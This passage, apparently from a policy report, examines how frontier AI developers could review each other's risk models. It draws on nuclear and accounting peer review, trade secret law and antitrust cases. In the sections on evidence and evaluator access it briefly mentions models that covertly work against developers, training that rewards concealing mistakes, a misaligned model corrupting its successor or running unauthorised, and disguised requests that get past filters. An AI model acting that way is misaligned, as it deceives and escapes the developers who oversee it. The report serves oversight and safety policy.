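The same incentives can produce unfair criticism. Suppose a reviewer exaggerates a minor problem, the host loses $15 million in contracts, and its five rivals divide the business equally. The reviewer's employer gains $3 million, the same amount that the honest finding was worth in the earlier example. In a fixed pair, the threat of a $10 million retaliation would deter the exaggeration. Under random assignment with a short memory, the expected cost of retaliation is only $2 million, so exaggerating is profitable.

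Any measure that protects honest reviewers from retaliation also protects dishonest ones. Anonymity is especially risky because a reviewer who never has to defend a finding in public can attack a competitor at little risk. The chair would at least need to know who wrote each finding, and the host would need a way to challenge it before outsiders saw it. A harsh grade from a competitor could also create legal problems, even if it was fair.

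The rules for nuclear peer review on evidence, consensus and the host's comments give some protection against hostile reviewers. For AI, the weak point is the shortage of accepted methods. If nobody has agreed on how much support an estimate needs, a hostile reviewer can always call it poorly supported.

### How American auditors reviewed one another

Accounting offers a test of whether competitors can grade each other impartially. For about 25 years, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work auditing the financial statements of other companies. The profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up the programme in 1977 after a series of scandals. It was voluntary until 1989, when the AICPA made it compulsory for members that audited public companies, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47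 studies.

Each accounting firm had a review every three years. It could ask the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) or a private association of firms to assemble a team, or it could choose another firm to do the whole review. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the firm under review had chosen another firm rather than a team.

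The AICPA feared collusion, so it prohibited a firm from reviewing any firm that had reviewed it. Hilary and Lennox found no violations in their sample. The profession therefore ruled out the fixed pair, the worst arrangement in the model above.

Reviewers still had a reason to please the audit firm they reviewed, which could hire someone else next time. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after receiving one of the two worst opinions. A reviewer who expected to be replaced after a bad opinion could have softened its report even if the firm would never review it in return. Nuclear utilities have a similar power when they approve the members of the team that will review them.

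The best-known failure involved two of the largest accounting firms. Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, at the time and gave it a good report shortly afterwards.

The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that Deloitte's review of Andersen covered 240 audits and included extra checks because of Enron. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the profession's self-regulation, sent three or four of its own auditors to watch. Deloitte found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. It had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems.

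According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), Deloitte criticised Andersen's documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees and the written assurances it obtained from clients' managers. These faults did not change Deloitte's overall verdict. Soon afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron.

Deloitte may have been honest. Its reviewers examined a sample of audits to judge the firm's system of quality control, and a firm can have a sound system overall while one office makes terrible decisions for one client. But a reader who saw only the verdict would have learned nothing about that danger. Similarly, a nuclear PRA can earn good grades and still contain a serious isolated error.

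Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, had already been worried about the reviews. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) relays a newspaper account of an SEC staff report on the five largest accounting firms. The staff had found what they considered major mistakes, which the final peer reviews often ignored. The SEC dropped the report after its chairman changed in 2001.

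Reviews among the largest firms could be harsh, however. PricewaterhouseCoopers found that KPMG had often broken auditing standards. According to the SEC, KPMG's conflicts of interest with the client should have voided the audit in five cases. The business magazine CFO quotes a letter that reportedly called the results the worst from a review of a large firm in 15 years.

The Public Oversight Board had summarised the prevailing cynical view of peer review among accounting firms as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". In 2002, Congress ended peer review for firms that audited public companies. Through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which employs its own inspectors.

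### Whether the auditors' opinions carried information

Despite these scandals, clients seem to have learned something useful from the reviews. Hilary and Lennox tested this by counting how many public-company clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. They left out Andersen because Enron was already collapsing when Deloitte finished its review. Reviewers could issue an unmodified opinion, with or without a list of significant weaknesses. They issued a modified opinion for serious weaknesses and an adverse opinion for very serious ones.

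| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses listed | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, weaknesses listed | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

Clients might have been leaving bad firms anyway, so Hilary and Lennox also looked at the year before each opinion and found no significant link between the opinion and earlier changes in clients. Changes after the opinion were linked to weaknesses that clients could not have seen for themselves. Firms with no listed weaknesses were less likely to have clients whose misleading accounts led to SEC enforcement releases.

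The overall grades were less informative than the details. Reviewers gave 95.9 percent of firms an unmodified opinion but listed at least one significant weakness in more than half of those opinions. An AI scheme that published only "passed" or "failed" would omit most of this information.

The results may be a poor guide to AI. The typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and a single public-company client, whereas frontier developers look more like the five giants. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. The result for the worst opinions comes from only 41 firms.

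The most relevant result is Hilary and Lennox's finding that firms gave less favourable opinions when they reviewed competitors. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they were close neighbours. The less favourable opinions could mean that competitors were unfair, but Hilary and Lennox also read the letters in which firms responded to their reviews and found none that disputed the result. They were more worried that reviewers who did not compete with the firm under review were lenient. For AI, this suggests that some rivalry may be useful, at least when the developer under review has a chance to reply.

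They also found that firms that reviewed others received better opinions themselves, but this result is harder to interpret. The reviewing firms may have been better, since a firm that is good at auditing is presumably good at reviewing audits. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers were lenient with fellow reviewers.

Löhlein cites a 2012 study by Anantharaman, which found that firms that chose their own reviewers got more favourable opinions than firms reviewed by a team that the AICPA had assembled. Experienced reviewers were also more likely to criticise. A 1991 study by Wallace had found no significant link between the type of reviewer and the outcome.

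In a 2009 study by Casterella and colleagues, audit firms were more likely to face lawsuits or malpractice claims if their peer reviews recorded more weaknesses. This is encouraging because it links the reviewers' judgements to real problems. However, surveys in Löhlein's collection suggest that many users ignored the reviews. Almost two-thirds of companies' audit committees did not consider them when recommending an auditor.

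Firms under review also influenced what reviewers saw. In a 2006 survey by Russell and Armitage, almost half of the firms said they had worked on the selected audit files before handing them over. One-fifth could choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of those chose audits unlikely to draw criticism. An AI developer could do the same by tidying its test records or steering reviewers towards its best-supported estimate. Letting reviewers choose their own samples, as the nuclear procedure does, is therefore as important as who employs them.

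### What independent inspectors gained and lost

The PCAOB removed the conflicts of interest critics had complained about. It chooses the inspectors, who may not be current employees of audit firms, and it is funded by fees on public companies in proportion to their market value. The earlier Public Oversight Board had depended on the AICPA, which withdrew its funding after a dispute over the board's authority, as Lennox and Pittman note. An outside chair of AI reviews would face the same danger if the developers could stop paying whenever they disliked the results.

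Making inspectors independent meant losing reviewers who were still practising auditors. The full-time inspectors had 12 years of experience on average, but they had left the firms. Löhlein describes a 2009 study that found cases in which PCAOB inspectors overlooked the riskiest parts of an audit or drew the wrong conclusion. Most firms whose audits the inspectors criticised disagreed with them, as one might expect, but other surveys found that auditors generally considered the inspectors competent and fair. AI methods change so fast that someone who had left a developer two years earlier might already be out of date.

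Clients also learned less from the new reports. Lennox and Pittman found that the number of weaknesses listed in a PCAOB report did not predict whether a firm gained or lost clients. They attribute this to the PCAOB giving firms no overall rating and keeping criticisms of their quality controls confidential if they fix the problems within 12 months. The inspectors may have done better work than the peer reviewers, but clients could not see enough of it to tell good firms from bad ones.

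*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) compares several kinds of nuclear review and argues that the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) allows a more open discussion by keeping its results confidential. It also argues that reviewers tend to write more diplomatically when they expect publication. Reviews that a utility commissions for itself can be even more open, but they are vulnerable to hidden agendas. An AI scheme could publish grades and findings while keeping the working discussions private, which would probably make the report less candid but preserve more of the candour in meetings.

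The accounting profession's ban on reciprocal reviews would be hard to copy. Six developers make 15 pairs, so if reviews could go in only one direction within each pair, developers would have an average of 2.5 permitted reviewers each, and some of those reviewers might have no suitable specialist. A permanent ban would also rule out teams with members from all five rivals. Reviews would be easier to staff under a temporary ban, in which a company would have to wait a year before reviewing its last reviewer.

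One compromise would use rivals for their knowledge but let the outside chair choose the team. The chair could appoint two or three specialists from different developers and a third-party evaluator. A fund that no developer could cut off would pay for the review. The host could object to a reviewer over a stated conflict of interest, but couldn't delay the review until it got a friendlier one.

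## Reviewing methods that a developer keeps secret

Even a reviewer trusted to be fair returns to a competitor after the review. To assess a risk estimate properly, the reviewer may need to know how the host trains its models, which attacks get past its filters and what its next model can do. The host has good reason to hesitate to share this, since some of it would help rivals and some would help criminals. Nuclear utilities also have secrets, but under their review procedure they cannot use secrecy as an excuse.

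### The nuclear rule on proprietary material

Under NEI's 2020 procedure, reviewers can ask for any reference they consider relevant, and the fact that material is proprietary is not a reason to withhold it. The host can control access, for instance by showing a document only during the week on site or only on dedicated computers. It can also restrict some documents, such as an analysis of fire circuits, to the reviewers responsible for that subject.

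NEI generally lets the host choose what material to provide. If the host withholds too much, the reviewers may be unable to assess some requirements, and where inadequate documentation prevents an assessment, NEI considers it appropriate to record a finding against the host in the report. An AI scheme would need a similar rule so that a developer could not protect its weakest estimate from criticism by declaring the evidence secret.

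The host owns the final report, but the NRC receives the part about any newly developed method, with proprietary material removed. Linthicum (2020), in *Newly Developed Method Requirements*, told the NRC's safety advisers that the industry had expanded this part in response to comments from agency staff, who had watched trial reviews. This part now includes the assessment of each requirement and the wording of the findings, or the reason for closing them. The NRC can therefore see the reviewers' objections without seeing everything they read.

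Peer review of secret methods works in the nuclear industry partly because so many other methods are public. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC calls for standards for probabilistic risk assessment to be based on good practice in publicly available documents, since the standards may support safety decisions. A nuclear reviewer can therefore compare most of a model with published methods and needs the secret files only for the remainder. In frontier AI, most of the evidence may be in the secret files.

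### What an AI estimate rests on

The evidence behind an AI risk model is sensitive for several different reasons:

| Evidence | Who gains from a leak | What the reviewer needs to see | What a summary could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and compute | Competitors | What the training rewarded, and how much stronger the next model is likely to be | Rewards that taught the model to conceal mistakes |
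| Unreleased capabilities | Competitors | Test results for internal models, including versions from partway through training | A model that is already more capable than the estimate assumes |
| Safeguard designs | Attackers, and to some extent competitors | Which attacks each layer should stop, and which components the layers share | Two layers that fail together |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers | Known faults, how old they are and who could exploit them | One fault that defeats several safeguards |
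| Customer and misuse data | Attackers and competitors, while customers lose their privacy | A sample of real conversations, including some that the monitoring passed as harmless | Misuse that the company never counted |
| Dangerous biological or cyber knowledge | Attackers | The test questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme | A test that omits the hardest step |

Training records matter because a model can do well in safety tests for the wrong reason. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which OpenAI has admitted Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is providing selected training data, records of changes to the training, and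 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. An assurance from OpenAI that training did not reward deception would not help the reviewers, because they have to test that claim.

Reviewers don't need to see every secret method. A trick that makes training cheaper may be irrelevant to an estimate of how often criminals get past a filter, but it matters if the host argues that its next model will be only slightly more capable than the last.

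Access to unreleased models matters because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model might have corrupted its successor or begun running without authorisation on the company's computers. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place the company uses it.

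An accurate summary of a safeguard's test results can still be misleading. Suppose a host reports that its filter caught 950 of 1,000 harmful test requests, and enters a failure probability of 0.05 in its risk model. In the full results, the filter caught 882 of 900 plain requests but only 68 of 100 disguised ones. If real attackers disguise their requests, the failure probability should be 0.32, more than six times as high. A reviewer who saw only the summary would have no reason to object to the 0.05 figure.

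Anthropic's August risk report is an example of how a public version can lose detail. In that version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording would fit 1.3 equally well, and the difference is large if a decision depends on reaching two.

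The table also suggests that a host should treat different kinds of secrets differently. A rival is the riskiest reader of the host's training methods. But a rival's virologist probably knows as much dangerous biology as the host's own, so showing that person the test questions adds little risk beyond that of one more person seeing them.

### Why a reviewer can't forget

The NRC wants nuclear reviewers to use their own knowledge to compare a PRA's results with those for similar plants. Knowledge of other developers' risk models would be just as useful to someone reviewing an AI developer's model, but it would include things that those developers want to keep from each other.

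Suppose a reviewer learns that the host spent four months on a training method and then abandoned it. The reviewer's own colleagues later propose trying the same method. Even an honest reviewer who took no notes can't warn them without using the host's secret, but saying nothing would let them waste four months. A reviewer who opposes the idea for unrelated reasons still can't be sure that the host's experience played no part.

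Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a reviewer who uses a developer's secret without consent, in breach of a duty to protect it, may be liable. The Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the developer takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Trade secret law can also cover the knowledge that a method fails. Courts in many states treat a memorised secret like a copied document, so a reviewer who relies on memory may still be liable. The reviewer's employer may be liable too if it had reason to know where the idea came from.

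Lending a reviewer to a rival creates a legal risk for the lender as well as for the host. A company is free to use an idea that its own staff developed independently, but after one of its employees has reviewed a rival, it may have to prove that the idea did not come from the review. Its best evidence would be dated records from before the review, or proof that the reviewer had no contact with the people who had the idea.

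The host can't be sure that a court will prevent misuse in advance. In 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that delayed a former PepsiCo manager's start at Quaker, which made Gatorade, by several months. The judges accepted that he would inevitably draw on PepsiCo's plans in his new job. Californian courts have rejected that reasoning, and the 2016 Act doesn't allow a federal court to restrict someone's employment merely because of what the person knows. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where a host would do better to agree with the reviewer's employer, before the review, on what work the reviewer may do afterwards.

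### Ways to limit what reviewers take home

The simplest protection is a non-disclosure agreement that also forbids reviewers from using what they learn. It preserves the host's legal claim to its secrets and lets reviewers examine everything, so it doesn't keep them from finding defects. But the host may never discover a breach, let alone prove one. Some technology companies add a clause that lets people use whatever they remember unaided. Such a clause would spare reviewers the threat of a lawsuit, but it would give away most of what the host wanted to protect.

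The agreement also has to let reviewers give warnings. The 2016 Act protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to a government official. But a reviewer might find a serious danger that involves no violation of law, so the agreement should specify whom the reviewer may tell in that case.

In a reading room on the host's site, reviewers read the documents on computers with no outside connection and leave their notes behind. This is close to NEI's controlled setting. It prevents copying, but it protects files much better than ideas. In a review with four weeks of preparation and one on site, reviewers also have only one week instead of five to study anything the host keeps in the room. They might catch an arithmetic mistake in that time but miss an assumption that conflicts with something 200 pages away. A host could even put its weakest evidence in the room so that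 reviewers have less time to examine it.

A neutral intermediary could also hold the data and run the reviewers' queries. The reviewers might ask how many disguised requests got past both the refusals and the monitoring, and receive only the number. This keeps the host's raw records secret, but it also hides any problem the reviewers don't think to ask about. In the filter example, reviewers who asked only for the overall failure rate would get the same misleading 0.05.

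Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose 16 employees estimate the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher. The intermediary reports an average of 10 percent for all of them, and later an average of 8 percent for the 15 who work outside one small team. The 16 estimates add up to 160 and the 15 add up to 120, so the one employee on that team must have answered 40 percent. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to keep track of the answers it had already given and refuse some reasonable questions.

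It would also have to be neutral in fact. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes objections to Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

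Staged disclosure reduces the number of secrets that reviewers have to see. They start with summaries and ask for more only where the answer could affect a decision. Suppose ten attacks a year get past a model's refusals, and the host says that its secret monitoring system stops between 90 and 99 percent of them. Between 0.1 and 1 attack a year then succeeds. If the host's stated limit is two a year, the reviewers can leave the design of the monitoring system alone for now. If the limit is 0.5, they have to examine it. This approach fails when the host's range is wrong, so the reviewers should still open a few files that appear not to matter.

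A cooling-off period restricts what reviewers can work on after a review. For three months, for example, a returning reviewer could work on safety or publish research, but not train models or plan products. This doesn't limit what reviewers see, and each review affects their work for longer. In the earlier staffing example, three months after every review would add 1,872 person-weeks of restricted work a year, compared with 720 for the reviews themselves. Many specialists would refuse these terms. The methods they saw could also still be valuable when the restriction ended. If a training method lost half its value every six months, it would keep 71 percent after three months and 25 percent after a year.

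Structured access software can give reviewers more freedom than a reading room. They run their own tests on the host's computers, and the software releases only agreed kinds of results. They could attack an unreleased model without being able to copy it, or recalculate the risk model under different assumptions. But they can test only what the host has connected to the system. If it contained only ordinary customers' traffic, reviewers would not have found the contractor conversations that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters. They also could not use the software to learn whether an engineer had privately warned about such a gap. Reviewers would still need to interview staff and get a list of every way to access the model.

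### What developers have allowed outsiders to see

No developer appears to have shown its internal evidence to a rival's risk reviewers. In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. Third-party evaluators have seen much more, so the terms of their access are the best available guide to what a developer hosting a review might accept.

Those terms have often included control over publication. In August 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR for an evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it. Publication was still in dispute a year later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade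 secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Anthropic then agreed to unusually broad access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

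Even these exceptions could affect a grade. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how often the monitoring wrongly passes a real conversation as harmless. Architecture is a trade secret, but it may also determine how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier receive less information than METR does but can publish without approval.

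METR soon had to use its right to discuss redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

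METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion from another developer would be most useful in such cases, because its staff could compare the evidence with their own experience, but Anthropic was trying to keep the evidence from those same people.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule is useful for peer review because it puts refusals on the record.

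Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly because their scope is narrower. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. If another run produced the more dangerous behaviour, METR could do excellent work and still miss it.

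Developers already share some safety information with each other. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A company that discovers a new way around its model's refusals can warn the others, who can then correct their own failure estimates. Antitrust law affects how much they can share. But the agreement covers warnings, not grading each other's risk models. A warning contains only what the sender has noticed and chosen to pass on, while a peer reviewer also needs the records that the host thinks are unimportant.

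A reciprocal scheme could work around the worst conflicts by dividing the evidence among reviewers. A third-party evaluator with access similar to an employee's would examine training records and unreleased models, then give the rest of the team specific answers, such as whether a capability is within the range the host assumed. Specialists from rival developers would examine the safeguards, the biological and cyber tests, and the calculation. They would have to take the evaluator's answers on trust, so the report should list each grade that depends on evidence they did not see.

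## Antitrust exposure

A developer's consent to share its secrets with a rival doesn't make the exchange legal, because antitrust law protects customers and newcomers. Customers may pay more when competitors know one another's plans, and established companies may try to shut newcomers out. Nuclear utilities compete less directly than AI developers, so they face less antitrust risk from either problem.

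### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American law against collusion. Section 1 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement between separate companies. Two developers that independently decide to delay their releases do not break section 1, even if each correctly guesses what the other will do. Reciprocal peer review starts with an agreement, so the outcome of any lawsuit would depend on whether that agreement is reasonable.

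Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without studying their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and restrictions on output as agreements of this kind. The rule applies to "naked" restraints, whose only purpose is to limit competition. Companies can't defend themselves by showing that prices stayed low or that their motives were good.

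For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Companies whose scheme publishes reliable grades would have a good argument that it helps competition, because buyers can't easily judge for themselves how safe an AI system is.

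The companies couldn't simply argue that safety matters more than competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule against discussing fees before a client had chosen an engineer. The engineers' society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

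If a peer review violates antitrust law, injured customers and competitors can recover three times their losses, and any one participant may have to pay the whole amount. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue an honest peer review, but a private lawsuit is a realistic concern.

### When sharing information is unlawful

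Companies can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), makers of gypsum board had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can even make a market more competitive. Their legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Court also required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases and upheld the reversal of the companies' convictions.

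In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies, which employed 80 to 90 percent of the relevant workforce, had shared detailed salary data and used it to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case proceed under the rule of reason, although she had not alleged an outright agreement to fix salaries. The judges were more suspicious of information that was current or about the future, specific to particular companies, and unavailable to the public. The companies had also met to discuss the data.

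By these tests, an AI review is risky, because a handful of large developers would be exchanging recent, specific and secret information. But much of the riskiest material is of little use to a reviewer:

| Information in the host's files | How it could weaken competition | Does a reviewer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned prices | Rivals could match them or postpone discounts | No |
| Release date | Rivals could relax if the date is far off | Rarely, if they know which version and safeguards to assess |
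| Orders for computing power | Rivals could predict the host's future capacity | Only to judge how capable the next model will be, and a range may be enough |
| Customers' names | Companies could divide customers among themselves | Rarely, since the type of customer is usually enough |
| Failure rates of misuse filters | Rivals could stop improving once they are level with the host | Yes |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Rivals could infer how advanced an unreleased model is | Yes |

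A lawyer could remove the first four kinds of information from most files before the review. For the last two, the scheme would have to rely on access controls and limits on how reviewers may use what they learn.

### Three cases about standards and peer review

The Supreme Court case closest to the nuclear scheme involved ASME, one of the publishers of the PRA standard. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a design that included a time delay.

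A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He helped draft an inquiry to ASME about whether a device with a time delay would comply. The subcommittee's chairman, who had discussed the inquiry with McDonnell & Miller beforehand, wrote an unfavourable reply, which ASME sent on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

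In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The organiser of an AI review, perhaps the Frontier Model Forum, could therefore be liable for a biased grade that it knew nothing about. Under the nuclear procedure, disputes about what a requirement means still go to ASME as formal inquiries, the route that McDonnell & Miller abused. An AI review process should keep the host's competitors from answering such inquiries.

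*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) concerned peer review itself. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, declined a partnership in the local clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later helped review his work at the town's only hospital. He resigned before the hospital could end his right to practise there, then sued. A jury awarded him $650,000 on the antitrust claims, and the trial court tripled the award.

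The Supreme Court rejected the reviewers' argument that they were immune because Oregon law required hospitals to review their doctors. A state can shield private conduct from antitrust law only if it actively supervises that conduct, and no Oregon official had the power to overturn an unfair decision. That doctrine applies to states, but the Court also said in a 1940 case about oil companies that tacit approval from federal employees would not have given the companies immunity. A White House endorsement of AI peer review would therefore not protect developers who review each other's models without a law supporting it.

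Indian Head, the plaintiff in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. It wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic conduit in its widely adopted electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and a jury put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million.

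Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, had followed the association's rules. It claimed the legal protection given to companies that lobby a government, since many state and local governments adopt the association's code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. Similarly, a developer could not defend a rigged grade by showing that it had won the vote under the peer review scheme's rules.

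### A reviewer learns a release date

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from a product. It plans to cut the price by 20 percent in March because it expects a rival to release a new model then. One of its employees reviews the rival's risk model, sees that the release has slipped to June, and tells a colleague. The developer postpones the price cut by three months. If it sells the same amount either way, its customers pay $60 million more, and they could claim triple that amount, $180 million, in damages.

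The customers would still have to prove an agreement and a harm to competition. If the scheme banned release dates from the files and the reviewer broke that rule, the companies could argue that they never agreed to share dates. That argument would be much weaker if the review material routinely included them. The host could also be a defendant because it had joined the exchange, even though the leak had only hurt it.

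### A failing grade for a newcomer

Suppose four established developers review a start-up and grade its account monitoring "not met". Two banks then cancel their contracts, and an insurer refuses cover. If the grade is honest and the banks and insurer decided for themselves, the reviewers have a good defence. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), surgeons lost business after the academy called a new eye operation "experimental". A federal appeals court found no unlawful restraint, because the academy had not stopped anyone from performing or paying for the operation.

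The antitrust risk could increase if the reviewers' employers acted on the grade together. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association refused to approve a company's heater, and utilities that belonged to the association refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court treated this as a boycott and let the company sue. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other AI companies. If they agreed not to host any model with a failing grade, their position would be close to that of the utilities. It would be safer for each company to set its own policy.

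If a start-up sued over its grade, its lawyers would compare that grade with those of established companies. If reviewers had accepted the same weakness at one of those companies, or had written to colleagues about winning the start-up's customers, a jury might conclude that safety was a pretext. The review program could help rebut that claim by giving full written reasons, allowing appeals to people outside the industry, and leaving votes to reviewers who don't compete with the company under review.

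The standard itself can also favour large companies. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model clears it. If a standard required round-the-clock human monitoring that cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A requirement to catch a given share of test attacks would let the smaller company look for a cheaper method.

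### An agreement to hold releases

The proposal with the greatest antitrust risk is an agreement that no developer will release a model until reviewers have closed their findings on it. In a strict version, all six developers wait until every model has cleared review. If each model has an independent 80 percent chance of clearing review on time, the chance that all six do is about 26 percent (0.8^6). In roughly three out of four rounds, at least one delay would hold up models that were ready, and customers would have to wait for them.

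A court could see an agreement to limit releases as a naked restriction on output. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies that way. A milder version, in which each company waits only for the findings on its own models, looks more like product certification, and a court might apply the rule of reason to it. But the companies would still have agreed to limit one another's releases, and after *Professional Engineers* they could not justify that on public safety grounds alone.

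The nuclear rules on open findings don't create this problem, because the NRC decides what a utility needs for an application, and utilities don't promise one another to keep their reactors shut. AI developers could get much of the same effect if each decided on its own not to release a model with open findings and published that policy. They would have to avoid bargaining over the policies in private, since a court could infer an agreement from such talks. A regulator could also impose the rule on all developers.

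### Protections in existing American law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to joint research and standard setting. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. In the example of the delayed price cut, notification would reduce the claim from $180 million to $60 million.

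A 2004 amendment extended both benefits to organisations that develop standards. It covers writing and interpreting a voluntary standard and checking whether something conforms to it, which could include grading a risk model. But the organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. A body run by three large developers might struggle to show that it balances those interests.

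The amendment also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it, so the Frontier Model Forum might escape triple damages while Google or OpenAI still faced them. The amendment excludes agreements on prices or on dividing markets, and exchanges of commercial information that the standards work doesn't reasonably require.

Doctors who review their peers have stronger protection. Under the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which Congress passed while Patrick's case was in the courts, reviewers are immune from damages if they reasonably believe their action furthers the quality of care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor under review fair notice and a hearing, and reasonably believe the facts justify the action. Courts presume the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor under review proves otherwise.

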